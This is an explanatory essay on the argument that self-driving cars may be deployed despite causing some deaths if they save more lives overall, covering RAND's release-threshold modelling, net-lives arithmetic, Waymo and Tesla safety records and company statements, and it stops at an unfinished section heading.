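# The Acceptable-Risk Argument for Self-Driving Cars: Tolerating Some Deaths to Save More Lives

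## The argument, its three versions and the terms it uses

The acceptable-risk argument for self-driving cars is the claim that a company may put them on public roads, knowing that they will kill some people, if they prevent more deaths than they cause. Every fatal crash involving one raises the question of whether this is justified. The company cannot know in advance who will die or where, but it can know that someone will, because any fleet that drives enough miles will eventually have a fatal crash. Some developers and policy researchers accept the argument. Its opponents dispute that the cars would prevent more deaths than they cause, that this would justify releasing them, or both.

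### Road deaths today

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024. It estimates 36,640 for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles travelled, according to its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). Its newest estimate, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, down from 17,175 in the same months of 2025. Worldwide, road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). They are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29.

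A driverless taxi service in American cities could prevent only some of these deaths. More than half of the people who die on the world's roads are not in a car, and motorcyclists make up nearly a third of the dead. Many of them die in countries where no company runs such a service. American road deaths also change for reasons other than driverless cars. They fell from 43,230 in 2021 to 36,640 in 2025, about 15 percent, while people still drove nearly all the miles. Anyone who wants to estimate how many lives self-driving cars will save in 2035 therefore has to guess how many people would die that year without them.

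### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Human driving kills many people every year.
2. If developers deploy automated cars, fewer people in total will die on the roads than if they do not, even counting the people whom the automated cars kill.
3. Society should choose the policy under which the fewest people die.
4. So developers should deploy the cars, although some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

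Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is a prediction, and its supporters often back it with the share of crashes that human error causes, which *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, puts at more than 90 percent. That share is a fair guide to how many crashes a flawless driver could avoid, but a poor guide to how many an automated car will avoid, because software makes mistakes of its own, including some that an attentive person would not make. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, testified before the Senate soon after it finished its inquiry into the death that Uber's test car caused in 2018. It linked the large majority of road deaths to human error and said that automation could reduce them significantly, then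 discussed the pedestrian whom Uber's unfinished automated system had killed.

The second premise concerns net lives saved, meaning the deaths a deployment prevents minus the deaths it causes, compared with a stated alternative. Suppose a fleet takes over 10 billion miles of ordinary American driving. At the 2025 rate, about 110 people would have died over those miles with human drivers. If the fleet's death rate is half as high, 55 people die and net lives saved are 55. The fleet has probably spared more than 55 of the original 110 people, say 90, and killed 35 others who would have survived with human drivers.

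The third premise is a moral rule, which philosophers and lawyers have attacked. It also has a practical weakness, because its answer depends on which policies are compared. If the only choices are to deploy now or never, the rule clearly favours deployment whenever the cars are even slightly safer than human drivers. A longer list might include deployment on a few streets, deployment after an independent safety test, another year of driving with a trained person at the wheel, or measures unrelated to automation. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the WHO, said in July 2026 that all road deaths are preventable and "none are acceptable", and his agency's programme consists largely of safer roads, lower speeds and better enforcement. A supporter of the acceptable-risk argument can agree with his goal and still ask what to do while 1.16 million people a year are dying, but cannot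 attribute every road death to the absence of self-driving cars.

### Three versions that people run together

The argument has at least three versions, though public debate tends to treat them as one claim. Evidence that supports one version may not support the others.

According to the already-safer version of the argument, the system already drives more safely than the people it replaces. For this to be true, its death rate must be lower than a suitable benchmark, meaning the death rate of human drivers on the same kinds of road. The advantage must last when the company moves into new cities. The cars must also replace human driving, because a self-driving taxi ride that replaces a train journey adds risk.

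Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has the best public evidence for this version. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The gap was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

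This is good evidence about crashes and injuries but weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate, 50 million miles of human driving would result in about half a death, so a study of this size would have almost no deaths to count. The evidence also covers only one company. Developers must report their crashes to NHTSA, but reporting mileage is voluntary and only Waymo does it. Without the mileage, the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other developer.

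The learning version is that the system may be no safer than a human driver yet, or may even be more dangerous, but will become safer by driving in public, and that the later gain will outweigh the early deaths. RAND explains that the algorithms improve largely through experience of varied roads, weather and situations, which small fleets with trained people behind the wheel collect slowly. Nidhi Kalra, who led the research with David Groves, asked whether to allow the cars on the road "when they're like teenage drivers" or to wait until they match professionals.

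That trade saves lives overall only under certain conditions. The system must learn things from driving on public roads that it cannot learn, or cannot learn soon enough, from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. It must eventually pass the human benchmark by a clear margin. The only later savings that count are those that the early release brought forward. If a company's cars cause 20 extra deaths a year for five years, the early release must later save at least 100 lives that a more cautious programme would not have saved by the same date. RAND's work does not show that releasing cars worse than human drivers would save lives, because its main example starts with cars that are already 10 percent safer than the average driver.

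According to the delay version, each year of waiting leads to deaths that driverless cars would have prevented. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made the point at a symposium in 2016, after a year in which about 35,200 Americans had died on the roads: "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" The annual loss would start far below 35,200 and then grow. If driverless cars covered 1 percent of American miles in their first year, with half the human death rate, they would prevent about 180 deaths on 2025 figures, and a year's delay would lose those lives. If the delay pushes the whole programme back by a year, every later year also runs a year behind, and the total shortfall equals the number of deaths the undelayed programme would prevent in the last year counted. If the fleet drives half of all American miles by then, again at half the death rate, that is about 9,000 lives.

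Delay can cause very many deaths, provided that the delayed fleet would start out just as dangerous, and spread just as slowly, as the early one. The loss is smaller if developers use the year to make the cars safer, and smaller still if buyers adopt the safer cars more quickly. The delay version also assumes that the car is safer than human drivers or will become so by being on the road. Holding back a car that is more dangerous than a human driver causes no extra deaths if the car would learn nothing on the road that it could not learn elsewhere. It therefore matters when a speaker switches from one version to another, because Waymo's crash record cannot show that delaying some other company's cars is deadly.

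The RAND article combines the delay and learning versions, and its authors were more careful than the slogans based on it. Kalra thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, partly because a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

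### Who is driving, and who is watching

The three versions of the argument apply differently to different cars, and the terms for those cars are often confusing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Two of these matter most for the argument.

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times. NHTSA describes the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name, as are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. A few Level 3 cars drive themselves in limited conditions but need a person ready to take over on request. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and the people inside are passengers.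 Waymo's taxis work this way. There are no Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere without a human. NHTSA tells car buyers that no car on sale in the United States is self-driving and that every one needs the driver's full attention.

An automation level describes how the developer intends to divide the driving between person and machine, not how well the machine drives. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, aptly says in *Levels of Automation* (2023) that the Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars on the city's streets "strive for" Level 4.

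A test vehicle is a car that a developer runs on public roads to develop its system. It usually carries a safety operator, an employee whose job is to watch the road and the system and to take over when the system fails. If safety operators did this reliably, the developer could gather its miles at roughly the risk of ordinary driving, and the learning version would require people to accept very little added risk. But they do not do it reliably. In its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reviewed research from air traffic control, aviation and shipping and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They also get worse as the automation gets better, because a system that seldom fails gives them little reason to keep looking.

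Customers who use driver assistance can also stop paying attention, and unlike test drivers they are neither trained nor paid to monitor the car. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation contributed to two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and at Culver City, California, in January 2018. Crash rates for driverless taxis are therefore weak evidence about the safety of driver assistance, which depends on both the software and a human who may be inattentive.

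| Kind of car | Who owns it | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test vehicle | The developer | A paid safety operator | Uber's modified Volvo, 2018 |
| Customer's car with driver assistance (Level 2) | The customer | The customer, at all times | Tesla with Autopilot |
| Driverless taxi (Level 4) | The taxi company | Nobody in the driver's seat | Waymo; Cruise in 2023 |

Uber's car in 2018 was a test vehicle, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own unfinished system. It drove a fixed test route with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB judged that the system was intended to be Level 4, but Uber was not yet offering it as a replacement for human drivers. The learning version is the natural defence of such a car, and Uber could not have argued that the car was already safer than human drivers.

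Tesla's fatal crashes involved cars owned by the people at the wheel, who were legally the drivers. Some of the cars were running software that Tesla labelled "beta", the software industry's term for a product that its users are still testing. The label blurs the line between a product and a test, because the company learns from the driving while the customer supervises it. A bystander, meaning a person exposed to the car's risk who did not choose to ride in it, has no way of knowing whether an approaching car is a finished product or an experiment.

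### The main crashes by date

- 7 May 2016, Williston, Florida: a Tesla on Autopilot hits a truck that is crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, dies.
- 18 March 2018, Tempe, Arizona: an Uber test vehicle kills Elaine Herzberg as she walks her bicycle across a road.
- 23 March 2018, Mountain View, California: a Tesla on Autopilot hits a highway barrier, and its driver, Walter Huang, dies.
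- 25 April 2019, Key Largo, Florida: a Tesla with Autopilot engaged runs off the end of a road and kills Naibel Benavides Leon, a bystander.
- 2 October 2023, San Francisco: a driverless Cruise taxi hits a pedestrian whom another car has thrown into its path, then drags her; she survives with serious injuries.
- November 2023, Rimrock, Arizona: a Tesla on Full Self-Driving kills a pedestrian at the roadside.
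- 23 January 2026, Santa Monica, California: a driverless Waymo taxi hits a child near a school, causing minor injuries.

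## The case for deploying cars that are only slightly safer than people

RAND argued for early release without a model in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). It said that perfection may be unattainable, or too expensive for developers to pursue, and that insisting on it would keep "far-from-perfect human drivers behind the wheel". Kalra and Groves then made the best-known numerical case in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which estimated how many people would die during the wait for better cars.

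### Three release rules and 500 futures

Kalra and Groves compared three rules for letting companies sell automated cars. Under the most permissive, Improve10, a company could sell its cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, a difference no passenger could feel. Improve75 and Improve90 required cars to be 75 and 90 percent safer. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the three rules would allow cars with up to about 0.99, 0.28 and 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles.

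The effect of each rule over decades depends on how many people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve, and nobody knows either. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) therefore describes a model that lets users enter their own assumptions. They choose how fast driving would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how much of the driving they take over. They also choose how much extra travel the new cars encourage, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. Upgrades matter because people keep cars for many years, and a car that cannot take new software misses every later improvement. The model then calculates road deaths for each year with and without automated cars.

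The researchers ran about 500 combinations of these settings. Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them over the short term and in every one over the long term. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), put the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In many of the long-term cases it was more than half a million, according to passages of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). The agreement across combinations shows that the result holds up when the assumptions vary within the range the researchers chose, but it does not give the probability that the result is true.

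RAND compared two hypothetical futures. In one, companies start selling self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of American miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, and sales begin in 2040. More buyers want them from the start, so they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

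Neither of RAND's scenarios has happened on schedule. No American regulator ever imposed a 90 percent rule, yet NHTSA still tells car buyers that no car on sale drives itself. Developers have needed more time than RAND's example assumed to build a car that the permissive rule would have let them sell.

### The arithmetic of a slightly safer car

A short formula captures the effect in any one year. Let D be the number of people who would die in a year if humans did all the driving, and let s be the share of miles that automated cars take over. Let r be the automated cars' death rate divided by the human rate, so that r = 0.9 means 10 percent safer. Humans still drive a share 1 − s of the miles, and D × (1 − s) people die on those. On the automated miles, D × s × r people die. Adding the two gives:

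deaths per year = D × [1 − s(1 − r)]

Net lives saved are therefore D × s × (1 − r). With D at 40,000, close to the American toll in 2024, and automated cars on a tenth of all miles, the results are:

| Automated cars' risk relative to people (r) | Deaths on automated miles | All road deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (75 percent safer) | 1,000 | 37,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 (10 percent safer) | 3,600 | 39,600 | 400 |
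| 1.1 (10 percent more dangerous) | 4,400 | 40,400 | −400 |

At r = 0.9, newspapers could report 3,600 deaths in crashes on automated miles, but nobody could identify the 400 people the cars saved.

A small error in r is also enough to turn a net saving of lives into a net loss. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a House subcommittee that there was no proven, practical way to establish an automated car's safety before widespread use, because deaths are so rare per mile. The RAND model takes the car's safety on release as an input, but a regulator applying Improve10 would have to measure it, and could easily mistake a car that causes 400 extra deaths a year for one that prevents 400.

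Much safer cars can save as many lives as slightly safer ones while driving far fewer miles. Cars that are 75 percent safer than human drivers save 400 lives a year with 1.3 percent of the miles, while cars that are 10 percent safer need 10 percent of the miles. In any given year, then, a strict rule leads to more deaths only if it cuts the miles these cars drive by a larger factor than it raises their safety advantage.

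Over several decades the timing matters more, and adding up the formula year by year gives totals close to those in RAND's two futures. The sums below are based on D staying at 40,000 and the automated share of miles rising linearly to 80 percent, over 40 years for cars released in 2020 and over 30 years for cars released later. In the cases where the 2020 cars improve, their safety also rises linearly.

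| Release | Improvement | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, 10 percent safer | 90 percent safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2020, 10 percent safer | None | 96,000 |
| 2035, 90 percent safer | All of it before release | 576,000 |
| 2040, 90 percent safer | All of it before release | 432,000 |

The ratio of 840,000 to 432,000 is nearly the same as the ratio of RAND's 1.1 million to 580,000. RAND's totals are larger partly because Americans drive more each year in its example.

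Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, so cars that are slightly safer than people save few lives directly. Most of the gain comes from the much safer cars that follow and from starting sales earlier. If the cars of 2020 never improved, waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect ones would save more than four times as many lives.

Releasing the cars early would save many lives even if developers learned nothing from public driving. If they could make the cars 90 percent safer by 2035 entirely in private, releasing them that year would still save 264,000 fewer lives than releasing the first version in 2020, because buyers would start switching 15 years later. This largely explains why waiting never saved more lives in RAND's long-term results.

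### Releasing cars that are worse than people

RAND's comparison did not cover the boldest version of the learning argument, which is to release cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra said in her testimony that some policymakers might allow such cars if developers used early deployment to improve them rapidly.

Suppose a system that is 50 percent more dangerous than human drivers (r = 1.5) drives 1 percent of American miles for two years. The formula gives 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 200 extra deaths a year, or 400 in total. Suppose also that the experience helps the developer build the fleet in the first table that is 75 percent safer and saves 3,000 lives a year. That fleet would save 400 lives in 400 / 3,000 = 0.13 of a year, or about seven weeks. If the early release makes the fleet available more than seven weeks sooner, it prevents more deaths than it causes.

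A speed-up of only seven weeks would offset the 400 deaths, which is very little in a programme that lasts decades. But the deaths are nearly certain if the system really is that dangerous, while the speed-up is a guess. If public driving brings the safer fleet forward by a year, it saves 3,000 lives. If it makes no difference to the date, 400 people die and no lives are saved in return. A regulator who gives the one-year speed-up a one-in-five chance, and otherwise expects none, should expect to save 600 lives and lose 400. At one in ten, the expected saving falls to 300 lives, fewer than the 400 lost.

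The trade-off is worse when several companies each run such a programme. Kalra noted that developers' designs differ so much that one fleet's experience may be of limited use to another. If five companies do this, 2,000 people die, and the safer fleet has to arrive eight months earlier to offset those deaths.

So the case depends on whether driving on public roads speeds improvement, and by how much. Kalra and Groves thought it does. Kalra said in TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that cars get better by meeting "all sorts of weird scenarios". Groves went further, telling Mozes (2017) in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* that nearly perfect cars might be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment".

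Those encounters justify early release only if developers could not learn the same things as quickly from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, says that in about 95 percent of the cases in which an automated car crashes or disengages, the situation is routine for a human driver. That is a reason to doubt that rare and strange events are the main problem. Developers can stage many routine situations in advance. The best remaining argument for learning on real streets is that they may fail to guess which ones will confuse the software.

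Kalra herself advised Congress to begin with lower-risk pilot studies in constrained environments and to set a higher threshold for widespread consumer use. At the time, companies could sell at most 2,500 cars a year under each safety-based exemption from federal vehicle standards, and policymakers were considering raising the limit to 100,000. Kalra called the increase risky and proposed raising the limit only after a smaller number of cars had proved safe on the road.

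### Where the assumptions can fail

Improve10 sets the benchmark at the average driver, an average that includes drunk people, novices and owners of old cars. Kalra testified that alcohol was a factor in 29 percent of fatal American crashes. If sober drivers would have avoided all of those crashes, sobriety alone would cut fatal crashes by 29 percent, far more than Improve10 requires. A careful, sober driver might therefore be in more danger after switching to a car that only just met the rule. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly objects to comparing a new robotaxi, full of safety equipment and driving slowly on good roads, with all human drivers and their cars.

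In the formula, r should be the cars' risk relative to that of the particular human driving they replace. Kalra cited a study in which drivers over 85 were almost four times as likely to die in a crash as drivers aged 55 to 64. An automated car of ordinary quality could save many lives if it mainly replaced driving by very old people or by people leaving bars, but few or none if its customers were careful middle-aged commuters.

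Extra driving can cancel a small safety advantage. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the example of automated cars that are 20 percent safer but increase total driving by 30 percent, so crashes rise by 4 percent (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). This calculation treats all driving as automated, but the same reasoning applies to any fleet. If cars are 10 percent safer, 11 percent more miles are enough to cancel the benefit. Taxis also add miles by driving empty between customers. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry nobody for around half of their miles in California. A taxi that drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger has to be roughly twice as safe per mile as the private car it replaces to make the trip equally safe, or somewhat less because an empty car has no passenger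 at risk. The requirement is also lower if the trip replaces one in a human-driven taxi, which also drives empty between customers.

In RAND's example the cars also improve steadily, but software does not always improve. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety record after each major update, because the new version may drive differently. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be to blame. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly, but its director of safety research, Trent Victor, said every major update goes through rigorous testing. A bad update can reach a whole fleet at once and quickly cancel much of the benefit of a small safety margin. With 10 percent of American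 miles, a fleet at r = 0.9 saves 400 lives in a normal year. One month at r = 1.5 would cut that to 200.

RAND's model also leaves out hacking, which could affect many cars at once, as Groves acknowledged. A public backlash could stop deployment altogether. Groves thought an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". At 3,000 lives a year, that delay would mean 60,000 deaths, 150 times the toll of the learning programme above. Partly for this reason, the full report, like Kalra, suggested a "middle ground" between Improve10 and near perfection.

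### Whether other measures could save the same lives sooner

A fleet that is 10 percent safer than human drivers and drives a tenth of American miles would prevent 1 percent of road deaths, or 400 a year. By comparison, annual American road deaths fell by more than 6,400 between 2021 and 2025.

Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, thinks other measures are cheaper and quicker, including technology that stops drivers from exceeding the speed limit, smaller sport utility vehicles and pickups, traffic cameras, roundabouts, protected bicycle lanes and more buses and trains. He points out that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement. Speed cameras affect every passing car from the first day, while automated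 cars help only as they replace human driving.

Automatic braking is a more direct competitor, because it puts part of the automated car's technology into cars that people still drive. According to TTNews, automatic braking and lane-keeping sensors were already making such cars safer by 2017. As those cars get safer, automated cars have to meet a higher standard. Suppose braking systems and better enforcement made human driving 20 percent safer. A car 10 percent safer than the old average would then be 12.5 percent more dangerous than the new one, since 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. The RAND model includes a setting for how much ordinary cars improve. Anyone who relies on a 10 percent margin has to assume that ordinary cars will improve by less than that, or that automated cars will improve faster.

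Regulators also have better evidence about older technologies. NHTSA began evaluating vehicle safety technologies in 1975, and by 2014 it had covered nearly all the life-saving ones introduced since about 1960. A defender of early deployment can use the same history, because carmakers put many of those technologies on the road before NHTSA evaluated them.

Defenders also reply that society can pursue several measures at once. Zipper agrees, but he fears that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to streets. RAND itself has published a much broader programme, *The Road to Zero*, which ends with actions for engineers, carmakers, police forces, emergency medical services and others, aimed at eliminating American road deaths by 2050.

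Private companies pay for most of the development of driverless taxis, so a city can permit them without cancelling road improvements such as roundabouts. The comparison with other safety measures is therefore a strong objection to subsidising automated cars, or to presenting them as a substitute for safer roads, but a weaker objection to permitting cars that really are safer. Legislators have also often declined to use speed cameras and lower speed limits, which have been available for decades, so the lives these measures could save in theory may not be saved soon.

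The objection about extra driving also becomes weaker as the cars improve. If automated cars were 80 percent safer than people and total driving rose by 30 percent, deaths would still fall by 74 percent once all driving was automated. Some of the additional travel would be valuable. Kalra's testimony dealt at length with older people, disabled people and people without cars, many of whom cannot easily get to work, a doctor or their friends. A count of net lives saved includes the risk of their new journeys but leaves out the benefits.

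### The public-health case

The argument gained new supporters outside the companies in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that driverless cars were a public-health breakthrough. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he said that when he looked at Waymo's data on about 100 million driverless miles, it seemed almost too good to be true. More than 100 Americans die on the roads every day, and he said the country would have declared war on a disease that did the same.

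Slotkin compared the situation to a clinical trial that researchers end early because the treatment works too well to keep giving other patients a placebo. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier set this beside an opposing analogy from a writer with a forthcoming book on automated driving. That writer argued that a drug company whose trial killed patients could not excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling.

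Both analogies leave out part of how trials work. Deaths among treated patients do not by themselves end a trial, because researchers compare them with deaths in the control group. The drug-trial objection fails to that extent, since the companies make a similar comparison with the human crash rate. But Slotkin's analogy assumes safeguards that robotaxis lack. Researchers usually assign patients to the two groups at random, and an independent committee often reviews the results as they come in. Nobody randomly assigns journeys to robotaxis or human drivers, and most of the published evidence on Waymo comes from the company itself.

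In May 2026 Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians, including a former US surgeon general, published an open letter. The letter, Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, cites a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles that found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers have on the same streets. Waymo's later figures, for more than 170 million miles, show a 92 percent reduction. The signatories ask state and local governments to remove unwarranted barriers to the cars. They also support continued investment in safer roads, speed enforcement, action against drunk driving and public transport.

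Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) pointed out that Waymo employees wrote the study of 56.7 million miles. Slotkin told Axios that nobody was paying him or Topol for their advocacy and that neither had a financial interest in a company that makes automated cars. To address the weakness in the evidence, the letter's signatories want every company to report its miles as well as its crashes, and want independent auditors to check the figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. They also say that automated systems are not all equivalent.

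Not everyone thinks Waymo's figures settle the matter. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that companies must report every serious incident and that anyone can download the data.

Even on favourable assumptions, the benefit over the next decade depends mainly on how many miles the cars drive. A *JAMA Surgery* forecast covered several combinations of adoption and safety, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If automated cars drove 1 percent of American miles and were 50 percent safer than people, they would prevent more than 67,000 injuries over the decade. If they reached 10 percent of miles by 2035 and were 80 percent safer, they would prevent more than a million. Kalra put American road injuries at 2.44 million in 2015, so a million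 is about 4 percent of a decade's injuries at that rate. One of the researchers said the best case would need a "monumental effort", according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto researchers explore whether fully automated vehicles could reduce traffic injuries*.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, has also warmed to the argument. In 2017 its director of government relations, Russ Martin, called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" because there was no agreed way to measure an automated car's safety or compare it with a human driver's. In July 2026, after IIHS published its comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it had been for seat belts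 and airbags. He criticised people who expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" more than 36,000 deaths a year with human drivers.

Adkins and the doctors were defending cars that appear to be far safer than people, and none of them endorsed releasing cars that are only 10 percent safer. Waymo's record also counts against one of RAND's premises. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, the condition under which waiting might lead to no extra deaths. Waymo now reports a 92 percent reduction in its worst crashes after about 170 million driverless miles, less than 0.01 percent of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If the figure is right, one company has passed the Improve90 standard for serious injuries with a fleet that is still tiny. Waymo took about fifteen years to get there, and its cars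 have driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so a car that can go anywhere may need much wider experience. A regulator could keep the Improve75 standard and still let Waymo expand on streets like those it already serves, but would have no published mileage for testing Tesla or Zoox against any of RAND's three rules.

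## How Tesla, Waymo and Cruise argued for accepting some deaths

The companies that build the cars have made the acceptable-risk argument too, usually after a crash or when answering a journalist. Tesla has made it most often and most forcefully, mainly for cars that a human must supervise.

### Tesla and the duty to release

On 20 July 2016, ten weeks after Joshua Brown died at Williston, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained in *Master Plan, Part Deux* why the company was selling partial automation instead of waiting for something better (Musk, 2016). He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He argued that it would therefore be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability.

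This is the already-safer version of the argument, but the plan also contains the other two. Musk expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of experience before they approved full self-driving. Tesla's fleet was collecting just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching 6 billion at that rate would take about five and a half years. He also expected a long wait for approval even after the software was far better than the average driver.

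Musk's moral claim had two limits. It covered Autopilot only "when used correctly", which leaves out drivers who stop watching the road, although a count of net lives saved has to include them. He also condemned only delays meant to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits, so by his standard a company could hold its software back for another year of testing without doing anything wrong. Tesla's later statements mostly drop the second limit. A writer for Fortune (2016), who fully expected the technology to save more lives than it took, had already criticised Tesla and Musk for becoming defensive after Brown's death instead of reconsidering how they presented Autopilot.

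In October 2016 a journalist asked Musk how far Tesla would be responsible if one of its self-driving cars crashed. According to Inverse, he said the company would accept responsibility for something "endemic to our design", then attacked the press for covering Autopilot crashes while neglecting the 1.2 million people who die each year in crashes with human drivers. The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill* reports that, in the same answer, he told reporters that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people".

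Patrick George and Michael Ballaban replied in Jalopnik's *It's Not Vehicular Manslaughter If You Criticize Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars* that this outlook was "an abdication of responsibility". Musk's accusation is also weak as a causal claim. An article causes a death only if it dissuades a reader whom the car would have saved, and the same article might teach a Tesla owner to keep watching the road, as Musk himself required in July. Also, no one could buy an autonomous vehicle in 2016, and the cars Tesla was selling needed supervision.

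In March 2018, a week after Walter Huang died in a crash at Mountain View, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been engaged. "No one knows about the accidents that didn't happen", it wrote in the same post, which CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018) reproduces. Tesla estimated that about 900,000 fewer people would die each year worldwide if every car were as safe as a Tesla. It compared one death per 320 million miles in its cars with one per 86 million in all American cars, then applied the ratio to the world's 1.25 million road deaths. It also cited a government finding that Autopilot cut crash rates by as much as 40 percent. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2018) questioned that finding because nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could see the data.

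The next major statement came from Tesla, which replied on X on 11 December 2023 to a *Washington Post* investigation. The newspaper had found at least eight crashes between 2016 and 2023 on roads where drivers could switch on Autopilot but Tesla had not designed it to be used, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla says it is ‘morally obligated’ to continue improving Autopilot*. Tesla called it "morally indefensible" not to offer such systems to more consumers, given what it described as "incontrovertible data" that they were saving lives. It later republished the reply as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024).

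In the same reply, Tesla stressed that these were Level 2 systems, that drivers were in control at all times, and that the driver in the Key Largo crash had accepted responsibility. Tesla thus credited the automation with the lives saved and held drivers responsible for the deaths. That division may make sense in a lawsuit, but a count of net lives saved should subtract any deaths caused by drivers who stopped watching because of the system.

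Musk made the argument more carefully for driverless cars. On an earnings call in April 2024, an investor asked what safety threshold unsupervised driving should meet. According to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024), Musk answered that if large-scale data showed conclusively that autonomous cars had, say, half the accident rate of human drivers, "stopping autonomy means killing people". He expected few regulatory barriers after that. He also expected passengers to treat the cars like lifts, which once had human operators who could be tired or drunk but which people now ride without a thought.

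The comparison with lifts understates what the public would have to accept. People stopped thinking about lifts because lifts very rarely kill anyone. If driverless cars did all American driving at half the 2025 death rate, about 18,000 people a year would still die.

By January 2025 Tesla was planning to start unsupervised driving in Austin that June, according to Fortune (2025). On the October 2025 earnings call Musk said that Tesla was being cautious with its robotaxis because even one accident would make headlines worldwide. In 2016 he had called it reprehensible to delay a release for fear of bad press. He could reconcile these positions by arguing that a public backlash would lead to more deaths than caution would, but critics of a fast release could make the same argument.

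### The people who never learn that they were saved

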